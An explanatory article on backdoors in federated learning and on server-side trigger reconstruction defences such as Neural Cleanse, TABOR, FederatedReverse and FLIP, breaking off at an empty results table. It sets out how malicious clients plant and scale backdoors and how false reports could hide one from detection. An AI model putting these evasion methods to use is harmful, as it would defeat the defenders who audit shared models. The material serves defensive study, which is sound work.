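# Detecting backdoors in federated learning by reconstructing triggers at the server

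## Federated training, backdoors and what the server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. A central server sends out a shared model, the participants (called clients) train it on their own data, and the server combines the results. For example, phones can jointly train a model to predict the next word a user will type without uploading what anyone has typed.

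The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. This lets a malicious client plant a backdoor in the shared model. The model then works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by the attacker whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Some defences try to recover triggers from the trained models, a method called trigger reconstruction, trigger inversion or reverse engineering. It requires a model and some inputs to try patterns on, but no access to the attacker's data.

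### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the standard procedure, federated averaging. At the start of round t the server holds a global model Gₜ, which is in effect a long list of numbers, the weights of a neural network. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them Gₜ. Client i starts from these weights and makes several passes over its own nᵢ examples, adjusting the weights each time in the direction that reduces its error. It ends up with a client model Lᵢ, and the server averages the client models:

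Gₜ₊₁ = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) Lᵢ

The sum runs over the selected clients, and n is the number of examples they hold together. The next round starts from Gₜ₊₁.

Many systems transmit the update uᵢ = Lᵢ − Gₜ instead of the client model. The server knows Gₜ and can add it back, so the choice makes no difference, as *FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues) points out. Work on attacks also often drops the weights nᵢ / n. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks and defences, counts every client equally because a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

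The server receives a full set of weights from each client, but no images, labels or record of how the training went. These weights define a working classifier, so the server can run it on any input and read the output, unless the system uses secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Searching client models for triggers requires being able to run them.

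The clients' datasets also differ from one another, for example in which labels they contain. Such data is called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"). McMahan and colleagues treat it as a defining feature of the federated setting, since the data on one person's phone is not representative of the population. Experimenters usually imitate it by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution. The lower the distribution's parameter α, the more each client's examples concentrate in a few labels. Dao and colleagues found α values from 0.2 to 0.9 in the literature, which makes detection rates from different papers hard to compare. Non-IID data also makes defense harder because honest clients' models differ from each other too, so a server that looks for outliers may well pick an honest client.

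### Backdoor, trigger and target label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a road-sign classifier to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a yellow square the size of a Post-it note appeared on it. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. To plant the backdoor, they added copies of training images with the square pasted on and the label changed, and trained on the mixture. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a Post-it on the sign.

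This backdoor affects stop signs only. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, use a broader definition, in which the trigger sends inputs of any label to the target label. They write the act of stamping a trigger onto an image x as

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here m is the mask, which determines where the image changes, and p is the pattern, which supplies the new colours. At each pixel, the pattern replaces the image if m is 1, and the image stays unchanged if m is 0. One of their triggers was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of a 32 × 32 road-sign image, so its mask is 1 at 16 of the 1,024 positions and 0 everywhere else. The size of a mask is the sum of its values, here 16. Values between 0 and 1 blend the image with the pattern. The attacks they studied did not need blending, but it allows a search to adjust the mask gradually.

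Some backdoors do not fit the formula because they require no change to the image. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made a model label green cars as birds, with the car's colour as the trigger. They argue that defences such as Neural Cleanse work only against pixel patterns in image classifiers with a limited number of labels.

Two percentages describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs it classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs it assigns to the target label. Careful experimenters exclude images that already belong to the target label when they calculate the attack success rate. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a pixel trigger with the target "bird" on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes, an attack that failed completely still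 scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds.

Clean accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test images do not carry the trigger. The road-sign model with the yellow square averaged 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor. On handwritten digits, a backdoor triggered by one bright pixel raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in four image classifiers. Each attack succeeded more than 97% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

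The averages hide some damage. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone who could compare the model with an honestly trained one might have noticed the drop. A federated server has no such reference for an individual client, and uneven accuracy is normal for clients with unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should accept client models even when their accuracy is low, since the purpose of federated learning is to benefit from the diversity of clients' data.

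### The attacks used to test defences

A client that simply trains on stamped images and submits the result has little effect in a single round, because averaging dilutes its contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this by scaling the update. In their version of the averaging rule, N is the total number of clients and η is a step size that the server sets:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η / N) Σᵢ uᵢ

The attacker trains a backdoored model X and submits Gₜ + γ(X − Gₜ), with γ = N / η. The factor γ undoes the averaging, and late in training the honest updates roughly cancel, so the new global model is approximately X. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 clients and γ = 100, one such submission immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task.

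Scaled updates are easier to filter out because they are large. Dao and colleagues found that the trimmed mean, an averaging rule that discards extreme values, cut the success rate of a one-round scaled attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0.8%. When attackers instead submitted modestly poisoned, unscaled models whenever the server selected them, the attack still succeeded 82.6% of the time under the same rule. This is a good reason to examine how a client's model behaves as well as how far its weights lie from those of other clients.

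In *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack), Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) cut one trigger into pieces and had each malicious client train on a single piece. No client trains on the complete trigger, yet the global model responds to it more strongly than to any one piece. On handwritten digits, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for a single attacker who used the whole trigger.

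That comparison now looks doubtful. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that it compares several attackers with one. They ran 875 federated trainings to separate the effect of extra attackers from that of splitting the trigger. Extra attackers raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect, and no benefit with the original compact layout. Dao and colleagues found the split trigger weaker than an ordinary one when the server selects clients at random. Another result in *SoK* matters more for reconstruction. In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the full trigger's success, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete pattern. A server that recovers one piece has therefore found a working trigger, though not the one the attacker intends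 to use. A defence tested only on the full trigger may leave the pieces active.

Backdoors also fade once the attacker stops taking part, because honest updates overwrite the weights that carry them. The attack in *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) relies on the fact that honest training changes a few weights a lot and most weights very little. The attacker finds the few percent of weights that moved most in the previous round's combined update and trains the backdoor without changing them. On next-word prediction, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy after 11 rounds, while the Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above that level for 67. Dao and colleagues report that the advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share one dataset, since attackers with different data avoid different weights. They also note that the original evaluation trained and tested the backdoor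 on the same data.

### The idea behind reconstruction

Suppose someone looks for one fixed change that makes a road-sign classifier label every image "speed limit". In a clean model, the change usually has to be large because it must outweigh the features of every other sign, but a small square is enough if the model has a backdoor for that label.

Wang and colleagues put this as an inequality. Let δ(y) be the size of the smallest mask that, with a suitable pattern, moves inputs of every other label to label y. If an attacker has planted a fully effective trigger of size |T| for target label t, then

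δ(t) ≤ |T|

because the trigger is itself such a change, and the smallest one cannot be larger. Detection needs something more, namely that δ(t) is much smaller than δ(y) for all the other labels. This does not follow from the definitions. It is an empirical assumption, and it holds only if the attacker keeps the trigger small and the other labels have no shortcuts of their own.

There is evidence that unpoisoned models can have shortcuts to a target label. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that optimises its trigger against the current global model. They found that the trigger changed the model's prediction to the target label on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any client had submitted a poisoned model.

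The search treats each label as a possible target and returns a candidate trigger for it, consisting of a mask and a pattern. It also finds candidates for models without a backdoor, since a large enough change to almost any image can make a model give it almost any label. The defence must therefore decide which candidates indicate a backdoor.

A false positive occurs when the server flags or down-weights an honest client as backdoored. The global model then loses information from that client's data, which may include most of the examples of some label if the data is non-IID. A false negative is a backdoored client that the server accepts as honest. A single false negative can be enough to backdoor the global model if the client scales its update, as the CIFAR-10 experiment showed.

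Neither error rate means much without the other. BackdoorIndicator, a detector in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, caught every malicious update in the test with split triggers. But only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious, so it flagged about six honest updates for each malicious one.

### Where the search can run

Clients can search for triggers themselves, since they already have data to test patterns on. In *FLIP* (2022), honest clients reconstruct possible triggers and train their own models to resist them. When the server averages these hardened models with the backdoored ones, the backdoor in the global model weakens. Malicious clients have no reason to cooperate, so the protection depends on the honest clients' share of the average.

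The server can also search the combined model for a trigger. Jia and colleagues average all the submitted updates into a provisional global model and reconstruct one trigger from it, because they expect a plain average to contain the backdoor. They then stamp that trigger onto clean images and count how often each client model predicts the target label. This requires only one search for all the clients, but the search may miss the backdoor if averaging has weakened it too much.

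Finally, the server can search each client's model separately before averaging them. It can then trace a candidate trigger to a specific client, and a backdoor that averaging would weaken is still at full strength. This takes much more computation. With ten clients in a round and ten possible labels, the server has to run a hundred searches instead of the ten needed for the combined model.

Both kinds of search at the server normally try out patterns on server clean data, a small set of unpoisoned inputs. Jia and colleagues assume that the server has such a set, possibly from a different domain than the clients' data. Dao and colleagues exclude such data from their benchmark because, they say, holding clean data at the server contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning.

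## Neural Cleanse applied to every client model

Wang and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019 for users who do not fully trust a trained model from a supplier. These users can run the model and have a graphics processor (GPU) and some correctly labelled images, but not the supplier's training data. A federated server is in much the same position with each client model, so several federated defences have borrowed the method. But the server receives many models in every round and has to judge them before training has finished.

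### The search for one label

The search takes one label t and looks for a mask m and a pattern p that together move images to t while changing as little of each image as possible. Over a set of clean images x, it minimises the average of

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|, with x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

Here f(x′) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the labels for the stamped image. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of t. It is 0.69 when that probability is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term is the mask size |m| multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is 0.01, shrinking the mask by 10 lowers the second term by 0.1, which reduces the total as long as the average loss rises by less than 0.1.

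The mask has one value for each pixel, and the pattern has one for each pixel and colour channel. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the search therefore adjusts 1,024 + 3,072 = 4,096 numbers, while the model's weights stay fixed. At each step, the program stamps the current trigger onto some images, runs the model on them and calculates how a small change in each number would affect the objective. Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the objective.

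If λ is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if it is too low, useless pixels remain in the mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the candidate moved more than 99% of the clean images to t. They report that detection was not sensitive to the exact percentage, but using the same one for every label makes the mask sizes comparable, since every candidate has to meet the same success threshold.

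The search can also stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a much smaller mask exists. The size it returns therefore tends to overestimate δ(t), the size of the smallest mask that works. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), a study of data poisoning, Neural Cleanse can get stuck this way and miss even simple patch triggers, the kind it is meant to detect.

The program repeats the search for every label, so a model with K labels yields K candidate triggers, each with its own mask size.

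### The anomaly index

Suppose a model has ten labels and the searches return masks of sizes 92, 88, 97, 101, 85, 94, 90, 99, 96 and 28. The last mask looks suspiciously small, and the anomaly index measures how suspicious it is.

The median of the ten sizes is 93. Their distances from it are 1, 5, 4, 8, 8, 1, 3, 6, 3 and 65, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 6.67, so the index of the last label is 65 / 6.67, or about 9.7. No other label has an index above 1.2.

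In a normal distribution, the median absolute deviation is about 0.67 standard deviations, so multiplying it by the constant 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large masks, which only mean that it is hard to make the model predict that label.

Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely affects them. The mean of the ten sizes is 87 and their standard deviation is 20.2, most of it due to the 28. The last label is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, and a second small mask would make both masks harder to detect this way. Medians also fail once half the labels have small masks, so Wang and colleagues assume that most labels in a model are uninfected.

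The test also needs more than two labels. With only two, both mask sizes are equally far from their median, so each label has an index of 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67 whatever the sizes are. Neural Cleanse in this form can therefore never flag a two-label model, such as one that sorts scans into "healthy" and "ill".

A label's index depends as much on the other labels' masks as on its own. Suppose the other nine sizes were 45, 60, 75, 90, 96, 110, 130, 150 and 170. The median would still be 93, but the scaled deviation would be 51.9, so the mask of size 28 would have an index of only 1.25. In the original example, the test would flag the last mask at any size below about 80, although a change that large hardly suggests a hidden trigger. The method works best if a model's uninfected labels are all about equally hard to reach.

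### Detection results in 2019

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They backdoored four of the models themselves with the method of Gu and colleagues, using a white square in the corner that covered about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models that the Trojan Attack researchers had already backdoored. Their attack uses triggers designed to strongly activate particular neurons, and the triggers in these two models covered 7% of the image.

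All six backdoored models had a label with an index above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. In two models the test also flagged labels that nobody had attacked.

| Model | Labels | Size of the attacker's mask | Size of the recovered mask | Labels flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Road signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
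| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

The recovered masks were smaller than the real ones in every case. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, and that the penalty on mask size removes any pixels the backdoor does not need. The recovered trigger appeared in the right place for the four white squares, but for the two Trojan Attack models it appeared somewhere else and looked nothing like the original.

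All the recovered triggers still made the models assign the target label to more than 97.5% of images, slightly more than the attackers' own triggers did. They also activated the same neurons, though sometimes less strongly. In Trojan Square, the neurons most relevant to the backdoor had an average activation of 2.1 on clean images, 8.1 with the recovered trigger and 17.1 with the original. So a defender can identify the backdoored model and its target label from a recovered trigger that does not resemble the attacker's. It is less clear how well such a trigger would work for other purposes, such as testing whether a second model has the same backdoor.

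Six models are a small sample, and all the triggers were solid patches or a watermark in a fixed position. Wang and colleagues also ran the search on the full training sets, although they report that test images worked about as well.

### What TABOR added

In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out to get cleaner triggers from the same kind of search. They first ran the search with the classification loss alone on a clean road-sign classifier and a backdoored one, and looked at the candidates that did not match the planted trigger. Some were made up of pixels scattered over the whole image, some were very large, and others were compact but covered the road sign itself, which would make almost any classifier fail. The candidate for the real target label covered the planted trigger but extended well beyond it.

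TABOR adds four penalties to the classification loss to discourage these flaws:

- **Size.** The first penalty grows with the values of the mask and with any colour that the pattern has outside the mask, (1 − m)p. For each of the two it adds the sum of the absolute values to a term based on their squares.
- **Scatter.** The second is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, again for both the mask and the colour outside it. A solid block has differences only along its edges, while isolated pixels have them on every side.
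- **Covering the object.** The third is ℓ(y, f((1 − m)x)), where y is the true label of the image. It is low if the model still recognises the image after the program has blanked out everything under the mask.
- **Superfluous pixels.** The fourth is ℓ(t, f(mp)). It is low if the trigger on its own, with no image behind it, makes the model predict t.

The third penalty is based on the assumption that attackers use geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner of the image. Guo and colleagues consider only these triggers because one in the middle might also hide the object from a human observer. A real trigger in the middle would incur the penalty.

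The first two penalties have two weights each and the others have one each, for a total of six. The program starts all six at low values. Whenever the candidate moves enough images to t, the program multiplies the weights by a fixed factor; otherwise, it divides them by the same factor. It stops when the penalties no longer change much.

TABOR keeps the test based on the median absolute deviation but applies it to a different score. For an image of d × d pixels the score is

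A = log(|F| / d²) + log(s(F) / (d(d − 1))) − log a₁ − log a₂ − log a₃

F marks the pixels that the candidate changes, |F| is their number, and s(F) is the scatter measure from the second penalty. The other three terms are success rates. Of these, a₁ is the share of stamped images that the model assigns to t, and a₂ is the model's accuracy on images with the masked area blanked out. The third, a₃, is the success rate when the model receives only the most important features of each stamped image. For a good candidate, those features are the trigger. The lower the score, the more the candidate looks like a planted trigger.

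For example, two candidates might each change 36 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, one as a solid 6 × 6 square away from the edges and the other as 36 isolated pixels. Both have a mask size of 36, so Neural Cleanse treats them alike. The scatter measure is 24 for the square and 144 for the isolated pixels, which makes the square's score lower by log 6, or about 1.8.

Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on 40 backdoored models, half trained on road signs and half on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The triggers were squares and Firefox logos of different sizes, in different corners. They measured precision, the share of the recovered mask that lies inside the real trigger, and recall, the share of the real trigger that the recovered mask covers. For a white 6 × 6 square at the bottom right of a road-sign image, Neural Cleanse had a precision of 19% and a recall of 75%, while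 TABOR had 87% and 97%.

That was one of TABOR's best results. It scored higher on the combined measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for 18 of the 20 road-sign models, but usually because its masks contained fewer wrong pixels. It often recovered less than half of the trigger. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse never recovered more than 14% of the trigger's area, and three of its masks did not overlap the trigger. TABOR also did poorly on the logos there, with recall below 30% at every size.

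In these tests Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and once reported one in a clean model. Guo and colleagues report that TABOR correctly classified every model as backdoored or clean, although it typically flagged some extra labels in the backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse's failures are hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, for whom it succeeded every time on similar road-sign models. Part of the reason may be that Wang and colleagues used square triggers of 16 pixels on road signs, while those in *TABOR* had between 36 and 196 pixels, up to a fifth of the image. The inequality δ(t) ≤ |T| guarantees a small mask only if the trigger is small. It also matters that Guo and colleagues were comparing Neural Cleanse with their own method.

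### From one model to C clients

To use Neural Cleanse in federated learning, the server can treat each client model Lᵢ as a model from an untrusted supplier, which requires no changes from the clients. The server uses its clean data to run one search per label on each model. For each client, it calculates the median and scaled deviation of the K mask sizes, and it flags the client if any label has a small mask and an index above 2. It then averages the models of the remaining clients.

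Running Neural Cleanse on every client model takes K × C searches per round, where K is the number of labels and C is the number of clients in the round. Jia and colleagues trained their models for 200 rounds with ten clients and ten labels, which would require 20,000 searches, compared with 2,000 if the server searched only the combined model.

The search takes much longer when a model has many labels. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label for the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels on one GPU of the time. Checking ten such client models would take 52 hours per round. The searches are independent, so a server with a hundred such GPUs could finish in about half an hour, and today's hardware is faster. But the clients would still have to wait in every round, because the server cannot safely average the models until the searches finish.

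Wang and colleagues also describe a shortcut. The labels with the smallest masks after a few steps of each search mostly still have the smallest masks at the end, so they stopped all the searches early and finished them only for the 100 most suspicious labels, plus another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. This took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2, still found the infected label, and wrongly flagged nine labels instead of 23. Checking ten clients would still take 13 hours, and the shortcut saves no time on tasks with ten labels.

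The number of searches rises again if the attacker's trigger works only on images with one label, like the yellow square that made a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. A search for a trigger that works on images of every other label may miss it. Searching each pair of original and target labels separately takes K(K − 1) searches per model, or 900 in total for ten clients and ten labels. *FLIP* reduces the number of searches by first looking for one trigger per target label that works on all images, then searching only the most promising pairs.

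TABOR also needs K × C searches, and it has stricter requirements for the server's data. Guo and colleagues assume test images from the same distribution as the training data. TABOR's third penalty also requires the true label of each image, so the server could not use images of road signs to inspect a model that classifies animals and vehicles. Neural Cleanse does not need true labels for its objective, and Jia and colleagues ran the method on images from a different domain.

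### Half-trained models and skewed data

The models in the original tests had finished training, and the four that Wang and colleagues backdoored themselves classified at least 95% of clean images correctly. A client model in an early round may get most images wrong. The boundaries between its labels are still moving, and some labels may be much easier to reach than others even without an attack. The mask sizes then vary more, as in the second example above, and a real trigger may no longer stand out.

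Non-IID data can have the opposite effect and make the test flag an honest client. If all of a client's images have the same label, then after enough local training its model predicts that label for almost everything, and an almost empty mask is enough to move other images to that label. Real clients are rarely so extreme, but a client with many examples of two or three labels will tend to return a model biased towards those labels.

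All the client models in a round start from the same global model, Gₜ. If an earlier malicious update was accepted, Gₜ contains the backdoor, and so do the honest clients' models until their training overwrites it. The server may then find the same small mask in every client model and flag all of them. It can check for this by searching Gₜ as well, which raises the count to K × (C + 1), but it must then decide whether a client strengthened the backdoor or only inherited it.

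Despite these problems, searching each client model separately has advantages over searching the combined model. Guo and colleagues planted two triggers for the same label in one model, and both Neural Cleanse and TABOR recovered only one. Two malicious clients with different triggers could create the same situation in a combined model, whereas each client's own model would contain only one new trigger. If the attackers choose different target labels, the combined model may have several infected labels, which weakens a test that assumes most labels are clean. Splitting a trigger between attackers does not obviously help them either, since each client model should then respond to an even smaller patch.

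### Published systems

No published defence appears to run the full Neural Cleanse search on every client model in every round to decide which clients to exclude. The closest ones use it as a baseline. *DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) counts K × C candidate triggers per round for its own method, which needs much less computation. It compared running times with Neural Cleanse and TABOR on a round with 50 clients, found Neural Cleanse about 250 times slower than its own method, and concluded that neither Neural Cleanse nor TABOR is suitable for federated learning.

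*Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning* (Luo and Chow, 2024) also reconstructs a trigger from each client model, but for a different purpose. In the systems it studies, clients are allowed to plant backdoors as watermarks. A client can prove that it took part in the training by showing that it knows a secret pattern that makes the model give a strange answer. However, a malicious client can use its watermark as an ordinary backdoor, and two clients may choose similar patterns with different target labels.

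Luo and Chow's baseline reconstructs the triggers from all the client models in each round and makes the models forget them. After training, it teaches the global model to respond to the triggers only on artificial images, such as a client's name on a plain background. Luo and Chow call it impractical because it takes too much time and memory. Their own system, Sanitizer, changes the search for triggers in two ways.

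The first is to search only a small part of each model. To find the relevant part, the server trains a copy of the client model to get the server clean data wrong. Accuracy on ordinary images soon falls to the level of guessing, but the backdoor survives. Luo and Chow observed that the weights of the neurons involved in the backdoor change most during this procedure. For each neuron, or each channel in a convolutional layer, they therefore add up the absolute changes of its weights:

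UWC = Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

The units with the highest totals form a smaller network with the same layers, and the server looks for the trigger in that network.

The second change spreads the search over many rounds. The server performs some of the steps in each round instead of running hundreds on a client model at once, and the trigger and the target label emerge gradually. Together, the two changes reduced GPU memory use by 85% and made processing at least five times faster than the baseline. The speedup grew with the number of clients, because the server can process more of the smaller networks in parallel.

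A defence may not be able to adopt this design directly. A search that continues from round to round only works if the same client returns, but in ordinary federated averaging the server picks a new random subset of clients each round. A malicious client may also need only one round to plant its backdoor, long before a gradual search has found the trigger. Sanitizer avoids this problem because it treats watermarks and malicious backdoors alike and never has to exclude a client, but this also means its results can't be used to estimate how many honest clients a search of every model would flag.

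Other recent work inspects each client model without searching for a trigger. SURA, the system in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), makes each client model unlearn a few clean images and compares how the losses respond. With only ten images at the server, it reduced attack success to an average of 0.53% over six attacks on CIFAR-100. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 labels, Neural Cleanse would need 1,000 searches per round for ten clients, but it would give the server a candidate trigger to try on the other client models.

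## FederatedReverse: clients reconstruct the triggers and the server compares them

Neural Cleanse needs clean images, which the clients have plenty of but a federated server may lack. FederatedReverse (Zhao et al., 2021) therefore has the clients search for triggers on their own data and send what they find to the server. Kim (2022) describes the procedure in four steps in a blog post about the paper, also titled *FederatedReverse*.

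Each client searches the previous round's global model for one candidate trigger per label in the client's own data. The search uses the Neural Cleanse objective with an extra penalty on the mask and pattern together. A client with images of cats, dogs and birds sends three masks and three patterns to the server.

The server groups these reports by label and merges each group into a single trigger. It then scores the size of each merged mask with the anomaly index, but without the constant 1.4826, and treats a label as infected if its score is above 2. If it finds an infected label, the last step is to train the model on clean images that carry the merged trigger but keep their correct labels, so that it unlearns the backdoor. The server has no images, so the clients presumably do this training too. Kim reports, without figures, that the repair lowers the attack success rate and preserves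 performance on the main task.

Without the constant, a threshold of 2 is equivalent to a threshold of about 1.35 in Neural Cleanse. If the mask sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 9% of labels would fall that far below the median, compared with 2% under the original threshold. The score also treats unusually small and unusually large masks the same way. In the earlier example with widely spread masks, the suspicious mask of size 28 would score only 1.9, while the largest, of size 170, would score 2.2. The server would flag the label that is hardest to reach unless it also checked that the mask was small.

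FederatedReverse has the clients run the searches in parallel and the server runs none, though the total number of searches stays the same. The server also never has to run an individual client's model, so the updates themselves can stay hidden from it.

### An infected label without a culprit

The outlier test can show that the global model has a backdoor for a label such as "bird", but not who planted it. All the clients search the same model, so an honest client that finds a tiny mask for "bird" sends much the same report as an attacker who answers truthfully. The server therefore has no grounds for excluding either of them.

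The attacker can therefore plant the backdoor again in a later round, so the repair has to continue for as long as the attacks do. Detection also comes late, because clients can find the backdoor only after it is in the global model.

However, mistakes harm honest clients less than they would if the server filtered client models. A false positive, where the server wrongly considers a clean label infected, leads to some unnecessary training, but no client is excluded from the average for having unusual data. Non-IID data still causes problems in the search, since a client with only twenty suitable images may find a small mask that works on those twenty and few others.

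The repair also depends on what the search recovers. Lian and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair models with backdoors that malicious clients had planted using separate pieces of a trigger. When the pieces were in the corners of the image, the attack success rate after the repair was 23.0 points higher than for a backdoor trained on the complete trigger.

### What a dishonest client can report

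FederatedReverse relies on triggers reconstructed by the clients, some of which are the attackers. A malicious client can search honestly, invent its masks or copy them from an earlier round, and the server can't tell which it did because it has no images to test the masks on. How much damage this does depends on the merging rule, which the paper does not specify, according to Kim.

If the server averages the masks pixel by pixel, a single attacker among ten clients can hide the backdoor. The size of the merged mask is the average of the reported sizes. In the earlier example, the infected label has a mask of size 28 and the other nine labels have masks between 85 and 101. If nine clients report a mask of size 28 for the infected label and the attacker reports one of size 678, which fits in an image of 1,024 pixels, the merged mask has size 93, within the range of the other labels.

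Attackers can also make a clean label look backdoored. If two of the ten clients send empty masks for a label whose honest mask has size 92, the average drops to 73.6 and the score rises to 3.1. This is less serious because it mostly wastes training time, but it could distract from a real backdoor.

A pixel-by-pixel median would resist a few extreme reports, but it fails if the honest clients disagree about where the trigger is. When no pixel appears in more than half of the masks, the median is zero everywhere, so even a clean label gets an empty mask. The server could instead take the median of the reported sizes. Attackers would then need about half of the reports for a label to control the result. Two malicious clients would be enough if only three of the ten clients, including those two, have images of the target label.

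A more promising rule would have the server take the smallest mask that any client reports for each label and ask other clients to confirm that it works. Any client with images can test a small mask, and if it works, a small trigger exists. A false report of a large mask is harder to catch, because an honest client's search may also have missed a smaller one. Under this rule, one honest client that finds the trigger would be enough to expose it, provided most of the clients asked to confirm it are honest too. FederatedReverse, as Kim describes it, has no such check.

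### FLIP: hardening without a verdict

FLIP's honest clients keep the triggers they reconstruct and use them only to harden their own models. Malicious clients therefore have no trigger reports to falsify, but they can still submit any model.

The training is meant to increase what *FLIP* calls class distance, the size of the mask needed to move images from one label to another. To pick the most promising pairs of labels, a client tracks how the loss changes for images of each label during its first quick searches. Large changes suggest that two labels are far apart and can be pushed further apart. The client stores these estimates for later rounds.

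For a pair such as cat and dog, the client searches for triggers in both directions at once if it has more than five images of each. If it has enough cats but too few dogs, it searches only for a trigger that makes the model classify cats as dogs. This accommodates non-IID data but leaves some directions to other clients. The client then stamps the triggers on its images, keeps the correct labels and trains on the stamped and ordinary images together.

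FLIP has no outlier test. Honest clients harden their models against both natural shortcuts and planted triggers, so no one has to tell the two apart. The server averages all the models it receives, including the malicious ones. For attacks that continue in every round, FLIP also discards the finished model's prediction if its highest probability is below 30% for the two simpler datasets or 40% for CIFAR-10.

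### What the guarantee covers

*FLIP* describes the defence as provable. The proof concerns a model with a single linear layer, which computes a score for each label by multiplying the input x by a matrix of weights W. Suppose the hardening changes the weights by ΔW. The score of label t then changes by aₜ = (xΔW)ₜ, and the loss for label y changes from L to L′, with

minₜ aₜ − a_y ≤ L′ − L ≤ maxₜ aₜ − a_y

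For an image that carries the trigger, a higher loss on the target label y means that the model is less confident in that label. If hardening changes the target's score by −2 and the scores of two other labels by −0.5 and +0.3, the loss rises by between 0 and 2.3. If it instead changes the target's score by −0.5 and the other two by −2 and +0.3, the change in loss is between −1.5 and 0.8, so the loss could rise or fall.

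The second theorem connects this to the accuracy of the reconstruction. The attacker's trigger is d, a list of numbers added to the pixel values, and the reconstructed trigger is d + e, where e is the error. The theorem gives a tolerance r such that, if every entry of e is at most r in absolute value, the sum of the lower limits over all the stamped images is at least zero.

This guarantee is weaker than it seems. The lower limit can never be above zero, because the smallest of the changes cannot exceed the change for y. The condition therefore holds only if hardening lowers the target's score at least as much as any other label's on every stamped image. The loss then cannot fall, but the theorem sets no minimum for how much it rises and no maximum for the attack success rate. For clean images, the theorem gives an upper limit on the increase in loss but does not show that this limit is small.

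A defender also cannot check the condition, because the formula for r contains the reconstructed trigger and calculating e requires knowing the attacker's trigger. A shorter version of *FLIP* describes the analysis as taking "an oracle view". The error is also measured pixel by pixel, so it can be large even when the reconstructed trigger works well. For example, Neural Cleanse sometimes recovers a working trigger in a different part of the image from the original, and the error is then as large as the trigger itself.

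The proof also assumes one honest client, one malicious client, a single training step per round and attackers who follow the federated protocol. In an experiment with two clients and a linear model for handwritten digits, FLIP reduced the success of a continuous attack from 63.8% to 4.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 80.8%. The proof does not cover the larger experiments, which use deep networks.

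### FLIP's results

In those experiments, the server selected ten of 100 clients per round, four of them malicious, and the attacks began after the global model had converged. The data was non-IID, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Against attackers who each took part in only one round, FLIP reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 7.8%. Several simple averaging rules, including the trimmed mean at 5.8%, reduced it further and avoided FLIP's four-point loss in clean accuracy.

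FLIP's advantage appears when the attackers take part in every round. The table shows attack success followed by clean accuracy, both in percent. Krum is an older rule that keeps only the client model closest to most of the others.

| Continuous attack | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
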